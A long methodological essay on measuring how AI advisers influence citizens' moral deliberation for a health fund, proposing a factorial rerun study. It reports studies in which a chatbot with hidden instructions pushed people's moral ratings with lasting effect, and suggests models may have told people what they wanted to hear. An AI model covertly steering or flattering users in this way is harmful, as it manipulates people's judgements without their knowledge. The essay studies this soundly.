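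People's views moved by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for the questions on American politics, and 1.30 for the questions on chatbots. But Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models. The models differed significantly on one topic, emissions targets, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the 12 topics tested.

This is the best evidence here that changing the adviser may matter little, but it doesn't rule out differences the fund would care about. With six models and 12 topics, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two models would have to differ by about 0.6 points on a topic for the difference to be statistically significant. That is six points on the fund's scale, more than half of the spread of 10 assumed earlier. Many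 of the questions also depend partly on facts, and models trained on similar text may agree more about facts than about fairness.

Models may differ more when they are trying to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on two political issues. On the minimum wage, Claude's persuasive effect was more than one and a half times Grok's (0.167 against 0.107, each with a standard error of 0.014). The four models ranked in the same order on immigration, but those estimates were too uncertain to tell the models apart. The fund would need to know both how strongly each model can persuade people of an assigned position, which these figures measure, and which position it would favour if it weren't assigned one, which they don't.

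### Agreeing with the decision or the reasons

If citizens could pick their own adviser, they might choose one that already agreed with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 121 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers used a questionnaire about each person's values to infer which option that person would favour in eight everyday dilemmas.

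In one dilemma, someone must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. For a person who values kindness above achievement, the three advisers, with replies written by GPT-5.5, would say:

- go to the party, because being there shows that you care (the favoured decision and the person's own values);
- go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation (the favoured decision for other reasons);
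- stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself (the opposite decision, based on the person's own values).

When participants chose which adviser they would ask, they picked the third in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%. People may like a challenge that starts from values they share. But the preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advice first. The "favoured" decision was also only a prediction from the questionnaire, so some participants may have picked the third adviser because they agreed with its decision.

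Park and colleagues measured which adviser people would choose, not whether anyone changed their mind. Their distinction is still useful to the fund, because different advisers could persuade two groups of different principles and both groups could still give a rating of 60. The advisers' effect would not be visible in those ratings, but it could appear as soon as the groups considered another case.

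None of these experiments followed people through extended reflection, in which they could revise their principles, return with objections and test their conclusions on new cases. Lyu and colleagues come closest, but their first experiment averaged only about 2.5 exchanges per dilemma. Participants also judged alone or in front of actors, rather than deliberating with others. Park and colleagues used a 2026 model, but the studies that measured changes in moral judgement with an identified model used ChatGPT from 2022 and GPT-4o. These experiments can't show how much a current model would change the conclusions of a group that deliberated for a weekend.

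### Influence and steering

An adviser *influences* a group if the group reaches a different conclusion because of the adviser. This is often good. If half the citizens have misread the survival figures and the adviser corrects the mistake, their rating should change. An adviser *steers* a group if the change depends more on the adviser's own leaning, or on somebody's instructions to it, than on the reasons that bear on the question.

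One test for steering is whether opposite advice would have moved the group the other way. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, it apparently would have moved many people, even when the advice contained no reasons. It can be sensible to follow an expert who doesn't explain, but ChatGPT's verdict was a poor guide because it had given opposite answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Its influence therefore looks like steering, even though nobody intended it.

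Lyu and colleagues' results are harder to classify. Someone who hears a good argument for keeping promises, perhaps for the first time, has learned something. But they heard only one side, and under a different random assignment they would have learned the opposite lesson. As with the confirmation-seeking analysts, every argument could be defensible and the selection of arguments could still steer the conclusion. An auditor who checked the fund's transcripts for false facts and bad logic could miss this.

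Hewitt and colleagues propose judging an AI's influence, without having to know the right answer, by comparing the changes it produces with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same questions, where people had balanced briefings and heard opposing views. Across the 65 policy proposals, the two sets of changes were positively related, while the conversations about travel showed no such relationship. They take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable.

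That is reasonable as a first check, but people can move in the same direction for different reasons, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. They add that an AI with better information than a poll's briefing provides might rightly move people the other way. Whoever writes the briefing can also bias the poll.

The match was also incomplete, because opinions became less varied in the polls but slightly more varied after the AI conversations. That increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. If every adviser told the fund's groups what they wanted to hear, the spread would grow, but this would not count as an adviser effect because all the advisers would have caused it equally.

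An adviser effect can't measure steering for a similar reason. If two advisers both push their groups' ratings from 50 to 65, there is no adviser effect, even if both are steering. If only one adviser points out that poorer people tend to die younger, its groups may end up with different ratings because they heard a better argument rather than because it steered them.

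## Rerunning deliberation with people who cannot be reset

The most direct way to find out how another adviser would have affected the fund's citizens is to bring them back for a second weekend with that adviser. The problem is carryover, because they would return with their old arguments and answers in mind.

Suppose a citizen who came fresh to a question would give a rating of 60 after a weekend with adviser A and 45 after a weekend with adviser B, a difference of 15 points. Nobody can observe both ratings, because she can come to the question fresh only once. If she sees A first, she gives 60, and a later weekend with B might lower her rating only to 54. The observed difference would then be 6 points instead of 15, because of carryover from the first weekend.

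Some carryover is reasonable. If adviser A taught her a good argument, it would be odd to want her to forget it. But remembering it still spoils the comparison, because her second rating no longer shows the effect adviser B would have had alone.

### Does a conversation wear off?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, an experiment from April 2026, suggests that five minutes with a chatbot can still affect people's moral judgments two weeks later. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight scenarios of misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot and then rated the same scenario again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions to push the rating down if it had started above 5 and up if it had started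 below. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios a third time.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

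The lasting fall in the first row would be about 8 points on the fund's scale. The effects grew stronger over the two weeks according to the abstract, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

A bigger problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, because some were extreme by chance. The researchers check for this in the supplement by looking separately at the neutral-chat scenarios that people had first rated above 5. Those ratings held steady straight after the chat, when the ratings under pressure had already fallen, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks the neutral-chat ratings fell too, while the ratings under pressure stayed roughly where they were. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between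 the two sets of ratings also narrowed.

The control conversations weren't about morality, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's pushing from the effect of thinking about the misconduct for five minutes. Some of the change probably lasted, but how much is uncertain. An adviser not instructed to push might have a smaller lasting effect, but the fund's citizens would spend a whole weekend with theirs, which might increase it.

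### Ratings that drift by themselves

Citizens might also change their ratings between weekends for reasons unrelated to the advisers. Researchers gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas and asked in each whether someone should cause one death to save five. They asked again about a week later, after changing the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. On average, 49% of the ratings had changed. In 14% of cases, people had switched between thinking that the person should do it and thinking that they should not.

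These changes are a worry for philosophers because there was little sign that people had made them for good reasons. In a third round, people who had changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again. Those who said they had changed their mind after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. The other changes weren't necessarily arbitrary, since people may not notice or remember all their reasons. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as unstable, so the problem isn't limited to strange dilemmas about killing.

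The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, which gives the fund a rough idea of how much drift to expect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 on both occasions, the standard deviation of the change in one person's rating is

20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.66)) ≈ 16.5 points.

For the average of twelve people drifting independently, it is 16.5/√12, or about 4.8 points. A group that moved by 5 points between weekends might therefore have moved that far without an adviser. These figures could be too high, because people who have argued about a question for a weekend may hold steadier views than people who answer an online survey. They could also be too low, because any respondents who remembered and repeated their first answers would have made the judgements look more stable than they were.

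### Order effects among philosophers

Judging one case can affect how people judge the next, and this carryover can appear within minutes. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave versions of the trolley problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one version, someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In the others, someone pushes a hiker into its path or drops a person there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

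People who judged the switch case first gave it an average of 3.2. Those who had just judged pushing or dropping gave it 4.2, presumably because the switch now looked like another way of killing someone. Judging the switch first had much less effect on pushing, which was rated 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second.

Neither expertise nor reflection reduced the order effect, even though participants told to reflect took about twice as long. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later work has confirmed the order effects among philosophers.

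The evidence about general principles is more mixed. An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), found that the order of the cases also influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. 62% of philosophers endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other, while the later study found almost no difference (59% and 62%). This matters for the fund because its citizens are supposed to test their judgements against principles. If principles are less sensitive to order than judgements about cases, a long deliberation might undo some of the influence of whichever case came first. Neither study tested this, since participants only answered a questionnaire.

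### Four substitutes for a reset

#### Parallel groups

The fund's existing plan avoids carryover by using different citizens in every group. If the fund assigns advisers at random, the difference between the average ratings estimates the average effect of changing the adviser among people like these. That difference doesn't show what any particular citizen would have concluded with the other adviser.

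The difference between the groups can be much smaller than the share of people whose answers depend on the adviser. Suppose that 60% of citizens favour changing the fund's rules after talking to adviser A and 50% after talking to adviser B, a difference of 10 points. Perhaps only one citizen in ten would answer differently with the other adviser. But the figures would be the same if nine in ten would, with 50% in favour only after talking to A, 40% only after talking to B, and 10% after talking to either.

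In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise this kind of problem for research on the wording of moral questions. They argue that experiments that show each version to different people can't, on their own, accurately estimate how far wording affects moral judgements. They therefore tested the same people on both versions, which brings back the risk of carryover.

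#### Crossover with a delay

In a *crossover* design, half the citizens see A and then B, and the other half see B and then A, with a gap in between. Drug researchers use crossovers because they can compare each patient with themselves, and because a drug often leaves the body within a known time. The table continues the earlier example, assuming that everyone responds like the citizen described there and sticks partly to their first answer.

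| | First weekend | Second weekend |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 54 |
| B, then A | 45 | 51 |

Within each row, adviser A's rating is 6 points higher than B's, so the crossover estimate is 6 points, although the true effect is 15. If both advisers left the same carryover, such as a general increase of 3 points, averaging the rows would cancel it. Loyalty to a first answer doesn't cancel because it pulls the later rating up in one row and down in the other. The lopsided results for the switch and pushing cases suggest that carryover can also be stronger in one order than in the other. In the second weekend alone, A appears to produce lower ratings than B. Only the first weekend, which is a comparison of parallel groups, gives the right answer.

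A long enough delay would solve this, but nobody knows how long is enough. The Hong Kong researchers cite evidence that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days, and suggest that a chatbot's influence may last longer because it can tailor its arguments. They didn't compare the two directly. The effect of a really good argument might never wear off, and if the fund waited a year, some citizens would fall ill or lose a parent.

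The crossover is still worth running for a different purpose. It estimates how a second adviser affects people who have already heard from a first, which the fund needs to know if it is considering a second opinion.

#### Matched people

The fund could also pair citizens of similar age, health and opinions, and randomly assign one member of each pair to each adviser. This estimates the same average effect as parallel groups do, with less noise from differences between people. If the final ratings of matched citizens correlated at 0.5, the variance of the difference within a pair would be half that for two strangers.

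Two citizens matched on their starting rating may have given it for different reasons. Both might start at 50, one because she thinks age hardly matters and the other because he is torn between two strong views, and the same adviser could move them in opposite directions. Even the same people's ratings a week apart correlated at only 0.66, so a match on a single rating may not be very close. Asking about several specific cases before the weekend would improve the matching.

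#### Splitting a group midway

The last option is to have twelve citizens deliberate together on Saturday, then split them at random into two groups of six, each with a different adviser on Sunday. The citizens still remember Saturday, but because both groups share that history, their memories no longer give either adviser an advantage.

This estimates the effect of changing the adviser after a common start. It is the closest of the four to restarting a deliberation from a saved point, though it can't show what a different adviser would have done on Saturday, when the group was deciding what the question was about. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, random membership alone gives the gap between the two halves of six a standard deviation of about 11.5 points (20 × √(2/6)). Averaging over all twenty-four groups would cut this to 2.4 points, or less if Saturday's discussion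 had already brought the members closer together.

### Would perfect amnesia help?

None of these designs can erase a person's memory. Philosophers debating what makes a life go well have asked whether erasing it would help.

According to *full-information theories*, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew enough. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) builds up this idea in steps. In the simplest version, something is good for her if she desires it. But she might want a drug without knowing what it will eventually do to her, so the next version replaces her actual desires with those she would have if she were informed. She must also be able to understand the information and reason properly about it. And since descriptions may leave out what an experience is like, she must have lived all the lives open to her.

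By then she may have little in common with her actual self. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned to love difficult mathematics. That tells us little about what would be good for the actual labourer. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore proposed asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want, much as one might ask a well-travelled friend for advice.

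Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could become informed in the way these accounts require. If someone lived the possible lives one after another and remembered them all, the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. After being a surgeon in a large city, for example, she couldn't find out what village life is like for a person who has never left the village. The order of the lives would matter, as the order of the trolley cases did.

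The obvious remedy is for her to forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But her judgements at different times may then conflict, according to the outline of Sobel's argument in gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong. She might rank the village above the city at one point and below it at another, and the theory needs a rule for which ranking counts.

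Connie Rosati published similar objections in 1995. As Shemmer summarises them, comparing two experiences properly would require seeing them from both points of view at once, and some points of view exclude each other. A devout believer's experience of prayer and a committed atheist's might be an example. Becoming fully informed would also change someone's personality in ways she might dislike. Rosati's other objection, as Norlin (1995) describes it, starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. If she were told what her informed self wants for her, she might reply that this self isn't really her. Rosati is unsure how strong that reply is.

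Several philosophers have defended the theories. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that they can take account of a person's ideals about who she wants to be, because those ideals are part of what motivates her. According to gwern, he also thinks that a good enough memory would let her appreciate different points of view without occupying them all at once. Anton Tupa argues that she could assess a life by knowing the relevant facts about it, without having to live it. Stephen Campbell accepts that comparisons of lives will be imprecise, but points out that we can compare flavours of ice cream without perfect precision. He suggests comparing lives in pairs and using points to settle ties.

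Campbell's reply seems the strongest, because Sobel's argument is most damaging to a theory that promises an exact ranking with no errors. gwern makes the related criticism that demanding infallibility would rule out almost any moral theory. But Campbell's reply depends on how much the rankings vary. A few exceptions would hardly matter if nearly every order of lives put the village above the city, but if half the orders favoured each, calling the ranking imprecise would be too generous. Campbell hopes the judgements would converge. Nobody can check this for whole lives, but the fund can check it for a weekend's deliberation by comparing many groups.

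Another of Shemmer's examples shows a limit that forgetting would not remove. An informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. He would like his actual self to convert too, but the actual self has no good reason to do so. Similarly, adviser A might lead a citizen to care most about everyone having a reasonable span of life, when the arguments permit that view but don't require it. A perfect reset could show that she would have come to a different view with adviser B, but not which of the two views she should adopt.

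### Simulated participants

A language model that plays a citizen doesn't have this memory problem, because the fund can start a new conversation with the same instructions and none of the earlier arguments. In 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that groups of citizens deliberate about questions of value with help from AI, and that a language model learn to imitate their deliberations. The model could then simulate a deliberation on each new question, as many times as anyone wanted.

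Researchers have also simulated particular people. In 2024 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and his colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in each person's place. On a long-running national survey, the simulations matched about 69% of people's answers. The people themselves matched about 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers reported a relative accuracy of 85% (69/81). This is a fair way to score a simulation, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. But it tests whether the model can predict someone's existing opinions, and the fund needs to know how those opinions would change over a weekend of argument.

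In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found that language models shift their moral judgements when they talk in groups. Each of six models judged dilemmas alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed them for up to six rounds. In dilemmas where someone must directly harm one person to help others, such as pushing a man to his death to save five, all six models found the harm more acceptable after discussion, though for GPT-4.1 the change was significant only in groups of three. The models' judgements did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

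Human groups also become more willing to accept such harm, but Keshmirian and colleagues cite evidence that people in groups do so because they give more weight to the consequences. The models became either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between strangers and people close to them, depending on the model. A simulation with a different mechanism could match human groups on these dilemmas but not on the fund's question. For example, an impartial model might not favour members who had paid into the fund for decades, while many citizens would.

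The groups also consisted of copies of one model, whereas the fund's citizens start with different views. The groups had several rounds to reconsider, so some of the shift might come from the extra rounds rather than from being in a group.

Simulation also requires choices about which model to use, how to describe each citizen, and how much randomness to allow in the answers. In 2025 the psychologist Jamie Cummins compared 252 defensible ways of generating simulated survey participants and found that they varied substantially in how well they reproduced human data. No single setup was best, because one that ranked participants accurately might do badly at reproducing the correlations between questionnaires. An organiser who wanted a particular result could search through setups to find one that produced it, much as an analyst can search through specifications.

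Being able to reset a simulated participant doesn't make it representative of real people. Suppose the fund ran 10,000 simulated groups with adviser A, and their ratings averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error would be only 0.1 points, but it would measure only how precisely the runs estimate the simulation's own average. Real groups might average 45, and another 10,000 runs would not reveal the 15-point gap. The simulated citizens might also run on the same model as the adviser and find its arguments more natural than a person would.

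The fund could test a simulation by having it predict the adviser effect before the real groups meet. If the prediction were good, the fund could use simulated runs to help choose which advisers or orders of argument to try next with real citizens. But the test would cover only averages. Even if a simulation of one citizen perfectly predicted her rating with adviser A, nobody could check its prediction for her with adviser B, because she would already have met A.

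## Designing a rerun study that varies the AI adviser

No published study appears to have rerun a long moral deliberation with different AI advisers to see how far the conclusion moves. This section proposes a design for one. Researchers have used most of its parts before, but not together, and not on a question like the health fund's.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, came closest to this design. They asked groups of three to divide real money among charities. Each member privately proposed a split, the group talked for five minutes, and then each member proposed a split again. In the first of two studies, 68 groups did this three times, each time with new charities and a different AI model as facilitator. The order of the models was random. In the second study, 225 groups each went through three conditions in random order: Gemini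 as a summariser, Gemini following principles for good discussion, and no facilitator.

The facilitators made no significant difference to how closely members agreed, but they changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles facilitator than with none, and 3.8 less with the summariser. Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. They describe this analysis as exploratory. It involved 18 comparisons, across nine charities and two facilitators, but the reported p-values (below 0.001) are small enough to remain significant after correcting for that number.

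The fund can copy the random assignment and the private answers before and after. It can't reuse its groups, because it has only one question and a group's first discussion would affect its second answer. It therefore needs many groups, which is feasible at least for short tasks. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 281 live groups, some with GPT-4o as facilitator, and released their software.

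### The steps

1. Fix the question, the briefing and the exact version of each AI model.
2. Form twenty-four groups of twelve at random, and assign six groups at random to each of four advisers.
3. Vary the order of arguments and the framing independently of the adviser.
4. Collect a private rating from every citizen before and after the weekend, as well as the group's rating.
5. Publish the analysis plan in advance, including what will count as the same conclusion.
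6. Compare the groups' ratings, treating each group as one observation.

For step 3, suppose the fund uses two orders (the case for favouring the young comes first or last) and three framings (years of life saved, a fair span of life, and what the fund owes its long-standing members), assuming all three framings pass any screening it applies to moral forks. With four advisers, this gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, one for each group. Statisticians call this a *factorial design*. Every adviser works with each order three times and each framing twice, so a general effect of order or framing cannot make one adviser look different from another.

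The same twenty-four groups also let the fund compare the two orders, with twelve groups on each side, but the comparison is weak. If groups vary with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the orders has a standard error of 4.1 points, so ratings would have to differ by about 8.5 points to reach significance. And with only one group in each combination, the fund can't tell whether a particular adviser has an unusual effect under a particular order and framing.

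The pre-weekend private ratings in step 4 show which groups happened to start with more supporters of the young. By the earlier calculation, random membership contributes about 33 units of variance to the groups' ratings. If the fund could remove this from a variance of 100, it would gain about as much precision as from recruiting twelve more groups. The ratings taken afterwards show whether citizens privately accept what their group agreed.

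The fund should tell its citizens that on the second form they can repeat their first answer, adopt the group's, or give any other, so that nobody takes the form as a request to change. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) describes experiments with the same three stages, in which language models took the place of people and received this instruction before their final private answer. The fund could also ask citizens how certain they are at each stage, as in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), since an adviser might change how firmly people hold a rating without changing the rating itself.

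Organisers will be most tempted to skip step 5. The fund might say that two advisers lead to the same conclusion if their groups' average ratings differ by less than 5 points and most of their groups decide a list of specific cases the same way. The fund should base the 5-point margin on practice, for instance because a smaller difference would not change any patient's place in the queue. If it picked the margin after seeing the ratings, it could call almost any result stable.

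### Calculating the adviser effect

Suppose the groups with advisers A, B, C and D give average ratings of 52, 55, 58 and 71, and the ratings from groups with the same adviser have a standard deviation of 10. (In earlier sections, 10 was the standard deviation of all twenty-four ratings.) Each average comes from only six groups, so some of the variation among the averages is noise, which the fund has to subtract.

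| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four averages | (52 + 55 + 58 + 71)/4 | 59 |
| Variance of the averages | (7² + 4² + 1² + 12²)/3 | 70 |
| Variance expected from noise | 10²/6 | 16.7 |
| Adviser variance | 70 − 16.7 | 53.3 |
| Adviser effect as a standard deviation | √53.3 | 7.3 points |
| Share of total variance | 53.3/(53.3 + 100) | 35% |

The *F ratio* divides the variance of the averages by the variance that noise alone should produce, which gives 70/16.7 = 4.2. It has 3 degrees of freedom for the four averages and 20 for the variation of the twenty-four groups around them. If the advisers made no difference, a ratio this large would occur about 2% of the time. The calculation counts any effect of order or framing as noise, which makes it slightly conservative.

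The fund would have fairly good evidence that the adviser matters but a poor idea of how much. If the four advisers are a random sample of those it might have used, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the variance due to the adviser runs from about 1% to 91%. Running more groups with the same four would make their averages more precise but wouldn't show how a fifth would perform. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI measurements in general, explaining that repetition averages out random variation between runs, but only using several models averages out the effect of the model. With twenty-four groups, using eight advisers with three groups each would probably give a better estimate of how much advisers vary, though a worse one of each adviser's average.

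### Why one run per adviser would not do

A cheaper study might use four groups, one per adviser. Suppose they gave the same figures, 52, 55, 58 and 71. These are now single ratings, and their variance is 70, below the variance of 100 among groups that share an adviser. Four groups with the same adviser would typically span about 21 points from lowest to highest, and these four span 19. The ratings therefore give no evidence of an adviser effect, even though adviser D still looks unusual.

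In a real four-group study, the fund wouldn't know the figure of 100, because it comes from comparing groups that had the same adviser. The study would have no degrees of freedom left to estimate noise, so the fund couldn't calculate an F ratio. A single run per adviser can also put the advisers in the wrong order. If C's groups really average 58 and D's 71, one group from C would rate higher than one from D about 18% of the time.

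Researchers who test language models face the same problem. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much a model's performance changes when someone rewords the question, uses one run per wording. Its estimate of the effect of wording therefore includes any variation between runs, and the paper treats it as an upper limit.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated the variation due to the model, the instructions and repeated runs. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the instructions and 100 runs of each combination. Repeated runs of the same model with the same instructions accounted for 11% of the variance in the ideas' originality and 34% of the variance in their number. The choice of model accounted for 41% and 51%, respectively. Nobody has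 published such a breakdown for moral advice to groups, where the twelve citizens would also add variation.

### When the advisers seem to make no difference

Now suppose the averages had been 55, 58, 60 and 63. The F ratio would be 0.68, far from significant, but the fund would be wrong to announce on that basis that its conclusion doesn't depend on the adviser. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

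*Equivalence testing* tells these apart by reversing the burden of proof. It assumes that the difference is large enough to matter and tests whether the data can rule that out. The standard version, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*, uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is above the lower margin and one for whether it is below the upper margin. In practice, the researcher checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes.

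The fund's equivalence margins are −5 and 5 points. The averages for advisers B and C differ by 2 points, with a 90% interval from −8 to 12. The interval contains zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also extends beyond the margins, so the fund can't claim equivalence. Even if the averages were identical, the interval would run from −10 to 10, which is still too wide. If two advisers had the same effect, the fund would need about 69 groups per adviser for an 80% chance of showing that their effects were within 5 points.

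Campbell and Lakens (2019), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, give a test for several groups at once. It asks whether the advisers account for less than some share Δ of the variance in ratings. With *N* groups and *J* advisers, the p-value is the probability of an F ratio as small as the observed one, or smaller, if the true share were exactly Δ. That probability comes from a *non-central* F distribution, which describes F ratios when a real effect exists, with *J* − 1 and *N* − *J* degrees of freedom and a non-centrality of

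λ = *N*Δ/(1 − Δ).

For the fund, with Δ at 10%, λ is 24 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 2.7, and the F ratio of 0.68 gives a p-value of about 0.2. The result shows neither that the advisers make a difference nor that any difference is smaller than Δ. This was likely with only twenty-four groups, because even if the four advisers make no difference, the test has only about a 15% chance of showing that any difference is below Δ. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 110 groups, or about 1,300 citizens.

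Large studies can do much better. Campbell and Lakens reanalysed data from an experiment on whether knowing that a survey was about alcohol changed how much students drank. The original researchers had told 4,580 students in New Zealand different things about the survey and found no significant difference. The new test showed that what the students were told accounted for less than 1% of the variance in their change in drinking, with a p-value of about one in a billion.

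Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise projects that counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the new one found a significant effect. Anyone can meet that criterion by keeping the samples small. Under the same criterion, a fund that wanted to say its conclusion had survived a change of adviser would have an incentive to recruit fewer groups.

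### Four advisers may be worth fewer than two

Even a proper demonstration of equivalence shows only that the advisers agree, and they may agree because they are alike. Say that each adviser has a *lean*, the amount by which it raises or lowers its groups' ratings. If the leans have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation *r*, the average of *n* leans has variance

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

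For independent advisers this would be σ²/*n*. So *n* correlated advisers are worth as much as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

| Correlation | Four advisers | Ten advisers | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more advisers can't raise that figure above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

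In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the panel of nine AI judges mentioned earlier was worth only about two independent votes. The judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Giving the same model different instructions helps less than adding a different model. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Repeating one model helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of an item by the same model are worth between one and two independent ratings.

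The likely causes are hard for the fund to avoid. Developers train their models on much the same public text and tune them in similar ways, so all four advisers could pick up a moral view that is common online. Buying better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors.

The way error is measured inflates some published correlations between AI models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who gave 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if they had never seen the same text, because the outcomes are the same for both.

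All these figures come from tasks with right answers. Nobody knows the correlation for moral leans, and the fund can't estimate it from one question, because a lean shared by all its advisers shifts every average by the same amount. If the correlation were 0.6, the adviser variance of 53 would be only 40% of σ², the part that differs between advisers. The other 60%, a variance of 80, would come from a shared lean with a standard deviation of about 9 points, which the fund's calculation could not detect.

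### Judging the procedure and not the conclusion

Some runs will go badly. An adviser might invent a survival figure, or one citizen might talk over everyone else. The fund would have to identify these runs by assessing how each group deliberated, regardless of whether it likes the group's ratings. It can't leave this assessment to the citizens, because they may misjudge their own discussion. In Parisi and colleagues' study, participants often said that the AI facilitators had made the discussion more inclusive, yet members took turns about as unequally as they did without them.

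*MOREBENCH* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral scenarios for testing AI reasoning, offers a possible model. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote the scoring criteria, with at least 20 for each scenario. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, proceeds clearly, weighs the considerations against each other, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental. If a scenario had three criteria weighted +3, +2 and −3, an answer that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 3 points for the first and 3 for the third, or 6 of the 8 available (75%).

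The fund could have experts write similar criteria for its own question, such as "considers how long each patient has waited", and score the transcripts. It should expect several problems.

- The benchmark uses an AI judge to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, and the judge's agreement with human experts was only moderate (an F1 score of about 76%, where 100% is perfect).
- Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. The benchmark has a second score that corrects for length, and it changes which models do best.
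- About 83% of the experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

A more serious problem is that the criteria might favour particular conclusions. The researchers had experts write two sets of good arguments about 30 cases, one for a randomly chosen side of each case and the other for the opposite side. The sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a non-significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the criteria don't favour either side. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that two averages are equivalent, which requires an equivalence test, and the random assignment of sides weakens the inference further. If every rubric favoured one side by 20 points, the favoured side would land in each set about half the time, and the averages would still match.

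The choice of scoring model also matters. According to *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), differences between the texts accounted for only 34% of the variation in language models' scores on average, and for 13% when the models scored integrity. The rest depended on the model. If a fund used one AI to screen its transcripts, its results might depend on the screener instead of the adviser.

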